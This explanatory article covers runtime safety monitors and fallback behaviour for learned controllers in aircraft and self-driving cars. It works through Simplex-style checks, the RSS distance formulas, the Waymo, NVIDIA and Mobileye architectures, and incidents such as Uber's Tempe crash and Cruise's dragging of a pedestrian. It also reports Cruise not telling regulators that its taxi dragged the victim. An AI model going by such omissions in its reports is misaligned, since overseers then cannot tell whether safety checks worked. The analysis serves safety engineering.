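The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to accompany crewed fighters. In October 2026 Northrop Grumman announced the first autonomous flight of one candidate, the YFQ-48A Talon Blue. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Conducts First Autonomous Flight* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the aircraft taxied, took off, manoeuvred and landed by itself. The manufacturer's announcement is evidence that it completed these tasks once. An autonomous aircraft may use entirely conventional software, and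 a successful flight does not show what would have happened after a dangerous command.

Ancel et al. (2024) describe flight tests of a NASA safety system for small uncrewed aircraft. The system runs independently of the autopilot, which has no safety assurance. It estimates risk during the flight and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through a pilot. It is intended for flights over cities, where the consequences of a forced landing depend heavily on what is below.

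Monitors for learned perception are also starting to use methods already established in aviation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a technique that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals. A neural network locates features in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each location, and the system uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, and four points in an image provide eight measurements, so the system can use the extra information to check whether the points agree. This check can detect one badly placed point, but it would be much less able to detect an error that moved all the points consistently, such as mistaking a parallel taxiway for the runway.

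### How the cases compare

The table includes the amount of testing or service that the sources report, since most give no operating hours.

| Case | Primary controller | Fallback | Main evidence | Reported exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Roll to level and 5g pull-up | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved | 141 test hours; over 600 aircraft equipped by 2016 |
| Taxiing | Network that estimates the offset | Slow down or halt | Interventions with deliberately ill-trained networks | A few demonstration runs |
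| Boeing collision avoidance | Neural planner | Separate backup planner | Demonstrations, including a defective network | No total given |
| X-62A combat agents | Machine-learning agents | Safety pilot | No reported takeovers by safety pilots | 21 test flights |
| Guardrails on the X-62A | Human pilot | Level turn, blended with the pilot's commands | Altitude and position limits held; small load overshoots | 14 test points on 5 flights |

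The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has by far the longest record of operational use, but its pilots usually try to avoid the ground, and most need it rarely, if ever. A learned controller might make the same dangerous mistake on every flight, so the system's failure rate per flying hour with human pilots can't be used to predict its failure rate with a learned controller. The fraction of emergencies in which the system fails is a better guide if the learned controller creates similar emergencies. However, the controller could reach combinations of speed, bank and dive angle that neither test pilots nor unconscious pilots produced.

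The X-62A could support a more informative experiment because it has already carried combat agents and an automatic safety filter, though the published flights tested them separately. Researchers could train agents to try to exceed the filter's limits, as the human pilots did, and report every intervention and the margin that remained. Replacing the agent between flights without changing the filter would also test the claim that a sound safety layer does not need to be verified again when the primary controller changes.

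## Use in self-driving vehicles

Unlike the F-16's monitor, which uses a stored map of fixed terrain, a self-driving car's monitor must rely on assumptions about what other people on the road will do next. They may change lanes, brake without warning or step off the kerb.

### Why the car cannot guard against everything

A robust safe set protects a machine against every disturbance within stated limits. If a car's monitor treated other drivers as disturbances limited only by what their vehicles can physically do, it would have to keep the car off two-lane roads. An oncoming car 2 m to the side could swerve across that gap in one second with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, they close 40 m in that second, and neither has time to stop. Stopping earlier would not help, because the oncoming driver could still swerve into a stationary car.

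In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on all sides, can do nothing to guarantee that nobody will hit it, and that a rule against getting into that position would prevent it from driving at all. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

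"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" rejects proving safety by test driving for much the same reason Butler and Finelli gave for software, that the testing would take too long. It sets a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousand times lower than its estimate for human drivers. Confirming that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. The paper instead proposes a monitor that assumes other people behave within reasonable limits.

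### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It starts from five rules.

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
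5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the first rule, the worst case is that the leading car brakes as hard as the model allows, at $b_f$. The car behind takes a time $\rho$ to respond, accelerates at $a$ throughout that time, and then brakes at only $b_r$. If the two cars start at speeds $v_r$ (rear) and $v_f$ (front), the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

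Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 s, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

1. While responding, the rear car covers $20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 10.25$ m and reaches 21 m/s.
2. Braking from 21 m/s at 4 m/s² takes $21^2/8 = 55.1$ m.
3. The leader stops in $20^2/16 = 25$ m.
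4. The gap must be at least $10.25 + 55.1 - 25 = 40.4$ m.

The stopped obstacle in the running example is the special case $v_f = 0$. With braking of 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.3 s, the formula gives 41.5 m, which is the same as the example's switching distance with delays included.

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers use. With these parameters, both give the same following distance at 20 m/s, but the two-second rule gives too long a distance in town and too short a distance on the motorway.

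| Speed of both cars | RSS gap | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 14.1 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 79.1 m | 60 m |

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the car to make a "proper response". During the response time, the car may do anything within the acceleration limit. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision is by induction, like the one for Simplex, and it too holds for any driving software, so RSS can be used to monitor a learned driver.

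On a narrow road with oncoming traffic, the safe distance is the sum of the two cars' response and stopping distances. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side must brake harder. Suppose two cars approach each other, each travelling at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration limit. If the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other brakes at 3 m/s², they need 45.8 m between them.

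A separate formula covers sideways movement. Suppose two cars drive side by side, and each might accelerate towards the other at 1 m/s² for half a second before correcting at the same rate. They need half a metre between them, plus a small margin for normal wandering within the lane. RSS calls a situation dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways, since they can't collide otherwise. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car beside you drifts over, its driver has to stop the drift, and if you catch up with a car in your lane, you have to brake.

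The monitor can check the surrounding vehicles one at a time and apply the strictest limit. This works on an ordinary multi-lane road because the rules never require opposite actions, such as speeding up for the vehicle behind and braking for the one in front. The limits can conflict where roads of different shapes meet, at junctions or roundabouts, so RSS adds right-of-way rules.

RSS also settles the earlier case of a lorry following 10 m behind the car, where a monitor that tried to prevent both collisions had to brake early and gently. Under RSS, the lorry driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance, so the car may brake for the obstacle at up to 8 m/s². The fifth rule still requires the car to avoid the lorry if it can do so without endangering anyone else. If it can't, the lorry hits the car, and the lorry driver is to blame under RSS.

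### What the guarantee depends on

If every driver on a multi-lane road responds properly, no two cars collide. If only one car responds properly, it still won't hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than the model assumes.

That proviso fails if, for example, the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. A car following at 40.4 m would then hit the wreck at about 14 m/s if its own response were the worst the formula allows. Raising the assumed limit on the leader's braking covers more such cases but lengthens the gap. With no limit, the gap at 20 m/s is 65.4 m, because the car has to treat every leader as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

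The assumption about the car's own brakes matters even more. If the car can reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks from 40.4 m to 22 m. A manufacturer that wants its cars to keep up with traffic therefore has a reason to be optimistic about their braking.

The formula's proof also assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the leader might. Suppose the leader is a lorry that can't brake at more than 4 m/s² and the car behind can brake at 6 m/s². The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, but the car needs about 3 m, because it closes on the lorry before its own brakes act and for another 1.5 seconds afterwards, until their speeds match. An engineer who uses separate braking limits for lorries has to check for this case.

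Perception is a larger problem, since the RSS formula takes distances and speeds as given. If the car ahead may be 2 m closer and 0.5 m/s slower than measured, the required gap rises from 40.4 m to 43.6 m. If the sensors miss that car, RSS requires no gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing, in which at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving is then enough to validate a target of one fatality per billion hours.

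Using two subsystems reduces the test data needed because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Two independent subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is the target rate. But if just one in a thousand of the first subsystem's failures also disables the second, both fail together about 30 times as often as the target allows. Recordings of 100,000 hours would contain only about three failures of each subsystem, far too few to rule out a dependence that small.

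Another criticism, from *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS gives equations of motion but doesn't state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. The paper supplies a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers the objection by using a theorem prover to show that the rules for driving in one direction prevent collisions. It then compiles the model into code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses monitors derived from the model to measure how well simulated cars agree with it. Later research has also tried to fill the gaps in perception and parameters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an academic introduction to the model, cites a version that allows for uncertain perception and a study that calibrates the parameters on recorded human driving.

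Some people also saw the model as an attempt by Mobileye to avoid liability, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). Amnon Shashua, one of the model's three creators, replied that its purpose was to define safety, and that without a definition self-driving cars would never reach mass production. Both accounts can be true, because any definition of proper driving also determines who is at fault. That is a good reason to have regulators set the parameters instead of manufacturers.

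### How companies check a learned driver

RSS checks a plan against a list of objects with positions and speeds. An end-to-end self-driving system produces no such list, because its neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. A safety layer for such a system needs its own perception system, or the developers must make the network also output a description of the scene.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, argued for end-to-end learning when he presented the company's driving model, Alpamayo, in January 2026. In Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, he says the car drives naturally because it has learned directly from human drivers, and that it can handle rare situations by breaking them down into familiar ones. The second ability matters because nobody can collect an example of everything that might happen on the road.

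Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, considers a pure end-to-end system too risky because it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that someone using a car, unlike someone using a chatbot, can't refresh the answer (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that use end-to-end systems, but it is widely accepted that such systems are hard to understand and verify. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, acknowledged in a company announcement that end-to-end development rules out the traditional approach of designing and verifying a system part by part.

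Waymo also favours a few large models and trains its own from end to end, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its model differs in that it must also output objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, partly so that other software can check the result while the car is driving.

A separate onboard validation layer performs that check. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer tests every trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The validation layer therefore makes the final decision, as the monitor does in Simplex. But Waymo's layer itself uses AI, including reinforcement learning, so it is not the small, verifiable component that Sha had in mind. Waymo does not describe what the car does after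 a rejection.

Waymo's validation layer appears to share some perception with the system it checks, although Waymo calls the layer independent. In the model from which Waymo derives its onboard software, one network combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a single decoder, which generates both the trajectories and the signals for validating them (Waymo, 2025). If the layer relies on those signals and the first network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may be absent from both the plan and the check. In Bansal and colleagues' scheme, these networks would count as upstream functions, which a safety layer should not use.

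The public evidence covers the whole vehicle and doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles, and in 2025 claimed a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company also assesses each major software release against twelve acceptance criteria. A low crash rate could mean either that the learned driver seldom proposes dangerous trajectories or that the validation layer rejects most of them. A count of rejected trajectories, with the reasons for rejection, would help distinguish between these explanations.

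At 30 mph, 200 million miles is about 6.7 million hours. That is enough to compare the rates of common kinds of crashes with those of human drivers, but it is less than 1% of the billion hours in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target. Waymo also changed the software over the course of those miles.

NVIDIA's platform runs Alpamayo, a learned driving system, alongside a complete conventional perception and planning system that NVIDIA says is safety-certified. Huang said that the engineers can trace everything the conventional system does, and that it took six or seven years to build. A "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two systems. Alpamayo drives when the evaluator's confidence that it can handle the situation safely is high enough, and otherwise the conventional system takes over.

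This resembles Simplex, but a Simplex monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover after the next command, whereas the evaluator Huang described checks whether the learned model can handle the situation. A network can be confident when it is wrong, and a correct loss of confidence can come too late for the fallback to act. The evaluator would also tend to hand control to the conventional system in unfamiliar situations, which Alpamayo's reasoning is supposed to handle better than conventional software. The conventional system must at least be able to slow down and stop safely in those situations, even if it doesn't drive well in them.

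The two systems run in the same car, whose sensors Huang described as diverse and redundant. NVIDIA's operating system isolates safety-critical functions from other software to keep faults from spreading. According to NVIDIA, the operating system meets ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262, and the layer above it adds rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. The car may run a smaller model than the one shown on stage, since The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that the company means Alpamayo to be a "teacher" in the cloud, with reduced versions running on the car's own computer.

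Certificates for an operating system are good evidence that the computer will run its programs correctly, but not that the evaluator will make the right choice. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo without giving results. The first car with the platform, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, offers what NVIDIA calls Level 2++ driving. At Level 2, a human driver has to supervise at all times and is a second fallback that a driverless taxi would not have.

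Zheng and colleagues recommend a stricter separation than either company describes. In their scheme, a large general-purpose model may help interpret the scene and suggest plans, but it never controls the vehicle directly. A Simplex layer with a verified fallback surrounds the learned controller.

### Three systems that each may fail

Mobileye's design generalises majority voting so that no single part has to be fully trusted. Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but Mobileye points out that there is no majority if one system proposes turning left, another turning right and a third going straight on. The company therefore gives its three systems different roles.

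- The primary proposes an answer, such as where the lane is or which trajectory to follow.
- The guardian judges whether that answer is valid.
- The fallback produces an answer of its own, which the car uses if the guardian rejects the primary's.

Slides from Mobileye state a theorem about this arrangement. If each system fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ and the failures are independent, the probability that the car uses a wrong answer is on the order of $\epsilon^2$. This is because a wrong answer can get through in only three ways.

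1. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
2. The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
3. The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each requires at least two failures, so the total is at most $3\epsilon^2$. If each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails at most three times in a million. For the combination to fail at most once in a billion decisions, each system could fail no more than about once in 55,000.

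This is a much easier standard than Simplex sets for its safety layer, which has to meet the whole requirement alone, but it is enough only if the systems fail independently. Suppose again that each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, and that 1% of the primary's errors have a cause that also makes the guardian fail, such as glare in a shared camera. Those errors add ten failures per million decisions, more than three times the theorem's total. The slides list redundant sensors and algorithms as ways to reduce such shared failures, but the theorem assumes independence and is not evidence for it.

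The theorem also treats each decision separately. A fallback trajectory may be a good choice from the car's present position but still come too late if, during the previous second, the guardian accepted plans that left too little room to stop. RSS can check for this because its safe distance already includes the room needed for a proper response, and the slides include RSS in the overall design.

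Mobileye requires more than a low failure rate. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes the mean time between failures as a key benchmark so far, but one that leaves open how safe is safe enough. According to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye's architecture requires this time to be at least as long as for human drivers and also requires the car to take no unreasonable risks. The latter requirement addresses a car that does well on average but repeatedly makes an error that any attentive driver would avoid. The developer has to publish where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

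### Safe driving that fails the trip

All these layers check whether the next few seconds are safe, but a plan can pass that test and still strand the passenger. Suppose an electric car has enough charge for 12 km and has to collect someone 3 km away, then reach a charger 6 km further on. If the planner proposes a 4 km detour, a collision monitor would not reject it, but the trip would total 13 km and the car would run out of charge 1 km short of the charger.

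*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a monitor that checks a planner's commands against both driving-safety limits and the car's mission. A mission consists of checkpoints to visit, a goal, restricted zones to avoid and a fuel budget. The monitor simulates the planner's command for several steps and rejects it if any predicted state breaks a safety limit (on distance, time to collision or room on the road) or makes the mission impossible to complete. A fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

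The monitor was tested in a simple motorway simulator with a rule-based planner and injected faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste the budget. Each safety layer was tested in 108 runs with varied traffic and layouts. The table shows four of the six set-ups.

| Safety layer | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs with a restricted-zone violation | Fallback activations per run |
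|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission monitor, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The zero for Simplex is unsurprising, because that layer had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. Comparing the two mission monitors is more useful, since both had the rules. The one that checked only the present state activated the fallback more than five times as often as the other, but it intervened too late to save any missions.

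The car completed more missions when the monitor predicted further ahead, but the gain levelled off: it completed 52% with a one-step prediction, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight. Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the monitor rejected good commands when there were no faults. The rate rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. This pattern is probably noise, since the completion rates in that test (67%, 83% and 100%) are consistent with only six runs per setting.

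Tsai and Hariri analyzed 30 failed runs. The fallback acted in all of them but did not prevent failure, and in 24 the car broke a driving-safety limit. They conclude that the fallback was too weak, especially in dense traffic, and that detection was mostly adequate. The monitor's design may also have contributed to the failures. It simulates what happens if the car follows the planner's command, but does not check whether the fallback could still recover afterwards. Miller and colleagues showed with their three-state machine that a monitor of this kind can approve the step after which recovery is impossible. If the monitor had also checked the fallback's path, it would have rejected some commands earlier.

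A smaller test replaced the rule-based planner with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive on motorways. Each set-up had 36 runs, and the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Planner | Safety layer | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 10 of 36 |
| Neural network | Simplex, driving safety only | 9 of 36 |
| Neural network | Mission monitor with prediction | 27 of 36 |
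| Rule-based | Mission monitor with prediction | 27 of 36 |

The mission monitor's advantage is too large to be due to chance, while the difference between ten and nine is negligible. Both planners completed the same number of missions with the monitor, so the result seems to have depended more on the safety layer and its fallback than on which planner was used. The network did poorly on its own, but this is weak evidence about learned planners in general, because it had never been trained on missions and the researchers did not retrain it. The published results also omit collision rates, so readers can't tell from them whether either layer made the network a safer driver.

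### What a fallback must do by law

Regulators have begun to specify the fallback behaviour. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car reaches its operating limits, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. It slows in its lane, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², and switches on its hazard lights.

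Braking at that rate, the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 33.3 m for the emergency braking in the running example. It would also travel 200 m during the ten seconds of waiting if it held a constant 20 m/s. This fallback is therefore meant for problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway. The regulation requires a separate emergency manoeuvre for an imminent collision.

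A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the system to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The rules define this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

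## When the fallback acts on public roads

Rules that end with a stopped car are based on the assumption that stopping makes it safe. Incidents since 2018 provide evidence on whether that is true and whether the fallback acts at all. They are useful mainly for showing how a fallback goes wrong and, like the F-16's count of saves, don't give a failure rate. A car that brakes correctly for a cyclist seldom makes the news, so most successes go uncounted.

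### Uber: a one-second wait before braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, with one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events from the car's data.

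| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification changes between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle; the system does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it |
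| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system recognises an emergency and begins a one-second wait |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The wait ends; the system sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at almost exactly 20 m/s, the speed in the running example, and it detected the woman from about 107 m away. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it often treated her as stationary. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

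Uber had added the wait because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³, and it defined an emergency as a situation that required exceeding either limit. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard. This also gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her during that second. If braking within the limits could then prevent the collision, the system braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

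These rules work against each other when the obstacle is stationary. Under the two limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 42 m to stop. If the system first detected a stationary obstacle 30 m away, the car could not stop in time, and after a one-second wait the obstacle would be only 10 m away. The car would hit it without having braked hard. In an emergency, this fallback could work only if the hazard eased during the wait.

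Removing only the wait might not have saved the woman. The car was 22 m from her when the wait began, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. If the braking had built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

The Volvo's factory emergency braking could probably have done better than Uber's system, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly before Uber's system detected the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in an independent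 track test, a standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber switched off the factory system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from two systems, not because of false alarms. The operator was therefore the main fallback, and she spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn.

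Uber's concern about needless braking had some basis. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

After the crash, Uber removed the wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and made the system retain an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the new rules would perform at 45 mph.

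A more recent crash shows the value of braking even when it is too late to stop. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), Waymo said the car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. At 6 mph a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. Waymo didn't specify in its statement whether the learned driver or a separate safety layer applied the brakes.

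### Cruise: moving again after the stop

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

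Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says that the taxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the taxi later failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

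The taxi's fallback pulled over in response to a side impact that had not happened. Pulling over is reasonable after a side impact, since other traffic may hit a car that stays in its lane. A monitor that accepted only commands that are safe in every state consistent with its measurements would have kept the taxi still. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian just before the impact and had then lost track of her, so its measurements did not rule out that she was underneath. Although staying still carried some risk from following traffic, moving could have killed her.

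Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the company's explanation that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had dragged the woman. The omission mattered for safety as well as honesty, because a regulator who heard only that the taxi had stopped after the impact would have thought the fallback had worked. Much of the public evidence comes from Cruise's side. The safety analysis by Koopman (2024) relies mostly on two reports that Cruise commissioned,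 and the public version of the technical report is redacted.

### Waymo: a queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

The taxis were designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they would occasionally request confirmation from a person before continuing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests created a backlog. Some taxis waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, directed its vehicles to pull over and park, and returned them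 to its depots in waves.

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose 500 taxis each reach a dark junction every two minutes while moving, and ten people can each answer one request a minute. If the taxis ask for help at 2% of junctions, about five requests arrive each minute, and about five taxis are standing still at any time. If they ask at 5% of junctions, requests at first arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The queue grows until about 100 taxis are standing still, twenty times as many as before, each for about ten minutes. It then stops growing because the roughly 400 taxis still moving send only about ten requests a minute, which the staff can handle.

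Real streets would make this worse, since a stopped taxi can block others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free certain vehicles first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each vehicle independently.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Each taxi arguably did what Waymo had designed it to do. But a safety case that covers one taxi at a time misses this failure, because it assumes that help will be available whenever a taxi stops.

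Waymo's remedy was to give its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks Waymo had introduced out of caution. Whether that is safe depends on how often a human's answer changed what the taxi would have done, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. Three months later, US Senator Ed Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance operations. Markey (2026) says companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote staff vary widely.

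### Wuhan: a hundred cars stopping together

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on busy roads in Wuhan, China. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports a police statement that passengers got out safely and nobody was injured. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were reluctant to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

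The police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping in place. It also says that several following vehicles ran into stopped robotaxis, and that the emergency button and rear-seat phone did not bring effective help. The column is not an official finding, but 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), a Korean newspaper article, also mentions rear-end collisions and faulty emergency calls.

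If the column is right about the cause, the fallback worked as designed. A driver following at 20 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 63 m to stop, so the safety of a car that halts in a fast lane depends on the drivers behind it noticing early.

The average failure rate per car doesn't show the danger of many cars stopping at once. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the Wuhan fleet has more than 1,000 driverless vehicles. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops on average once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, about one car stops somewhere in the city each hour, and a small team can deal with it. If one shared fault causes all the stops, the rate per car is the same, but all 1,000 cars stop at once about every 1,000 hours.

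A fallback that works without the cloud would remove that shared cause. For example, the car could drive slowly to a safe stopping place using only its own sensors. The same Chinese column reports that a draft mandatory national standard, completed in June 2026, requires automated vehicles to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance by themselves. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China restored its authorisations for robotaxis in July after a suspension of several months.

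### In the way of an ambulance

A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo taxi stood across a street in Austin, Texas, while an ambulance was trying to reach a mass shooting. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got the car moved to a nearby garage. The passenger who had ordered the taxi said it blocked emergency vehicles for a couple of minutes. It is unclear from the reports whether a fallback stopped the taxi or it got stuck while trying to reach him.

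In July, NHTSA wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless vehicles entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. Under tighter rules, Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

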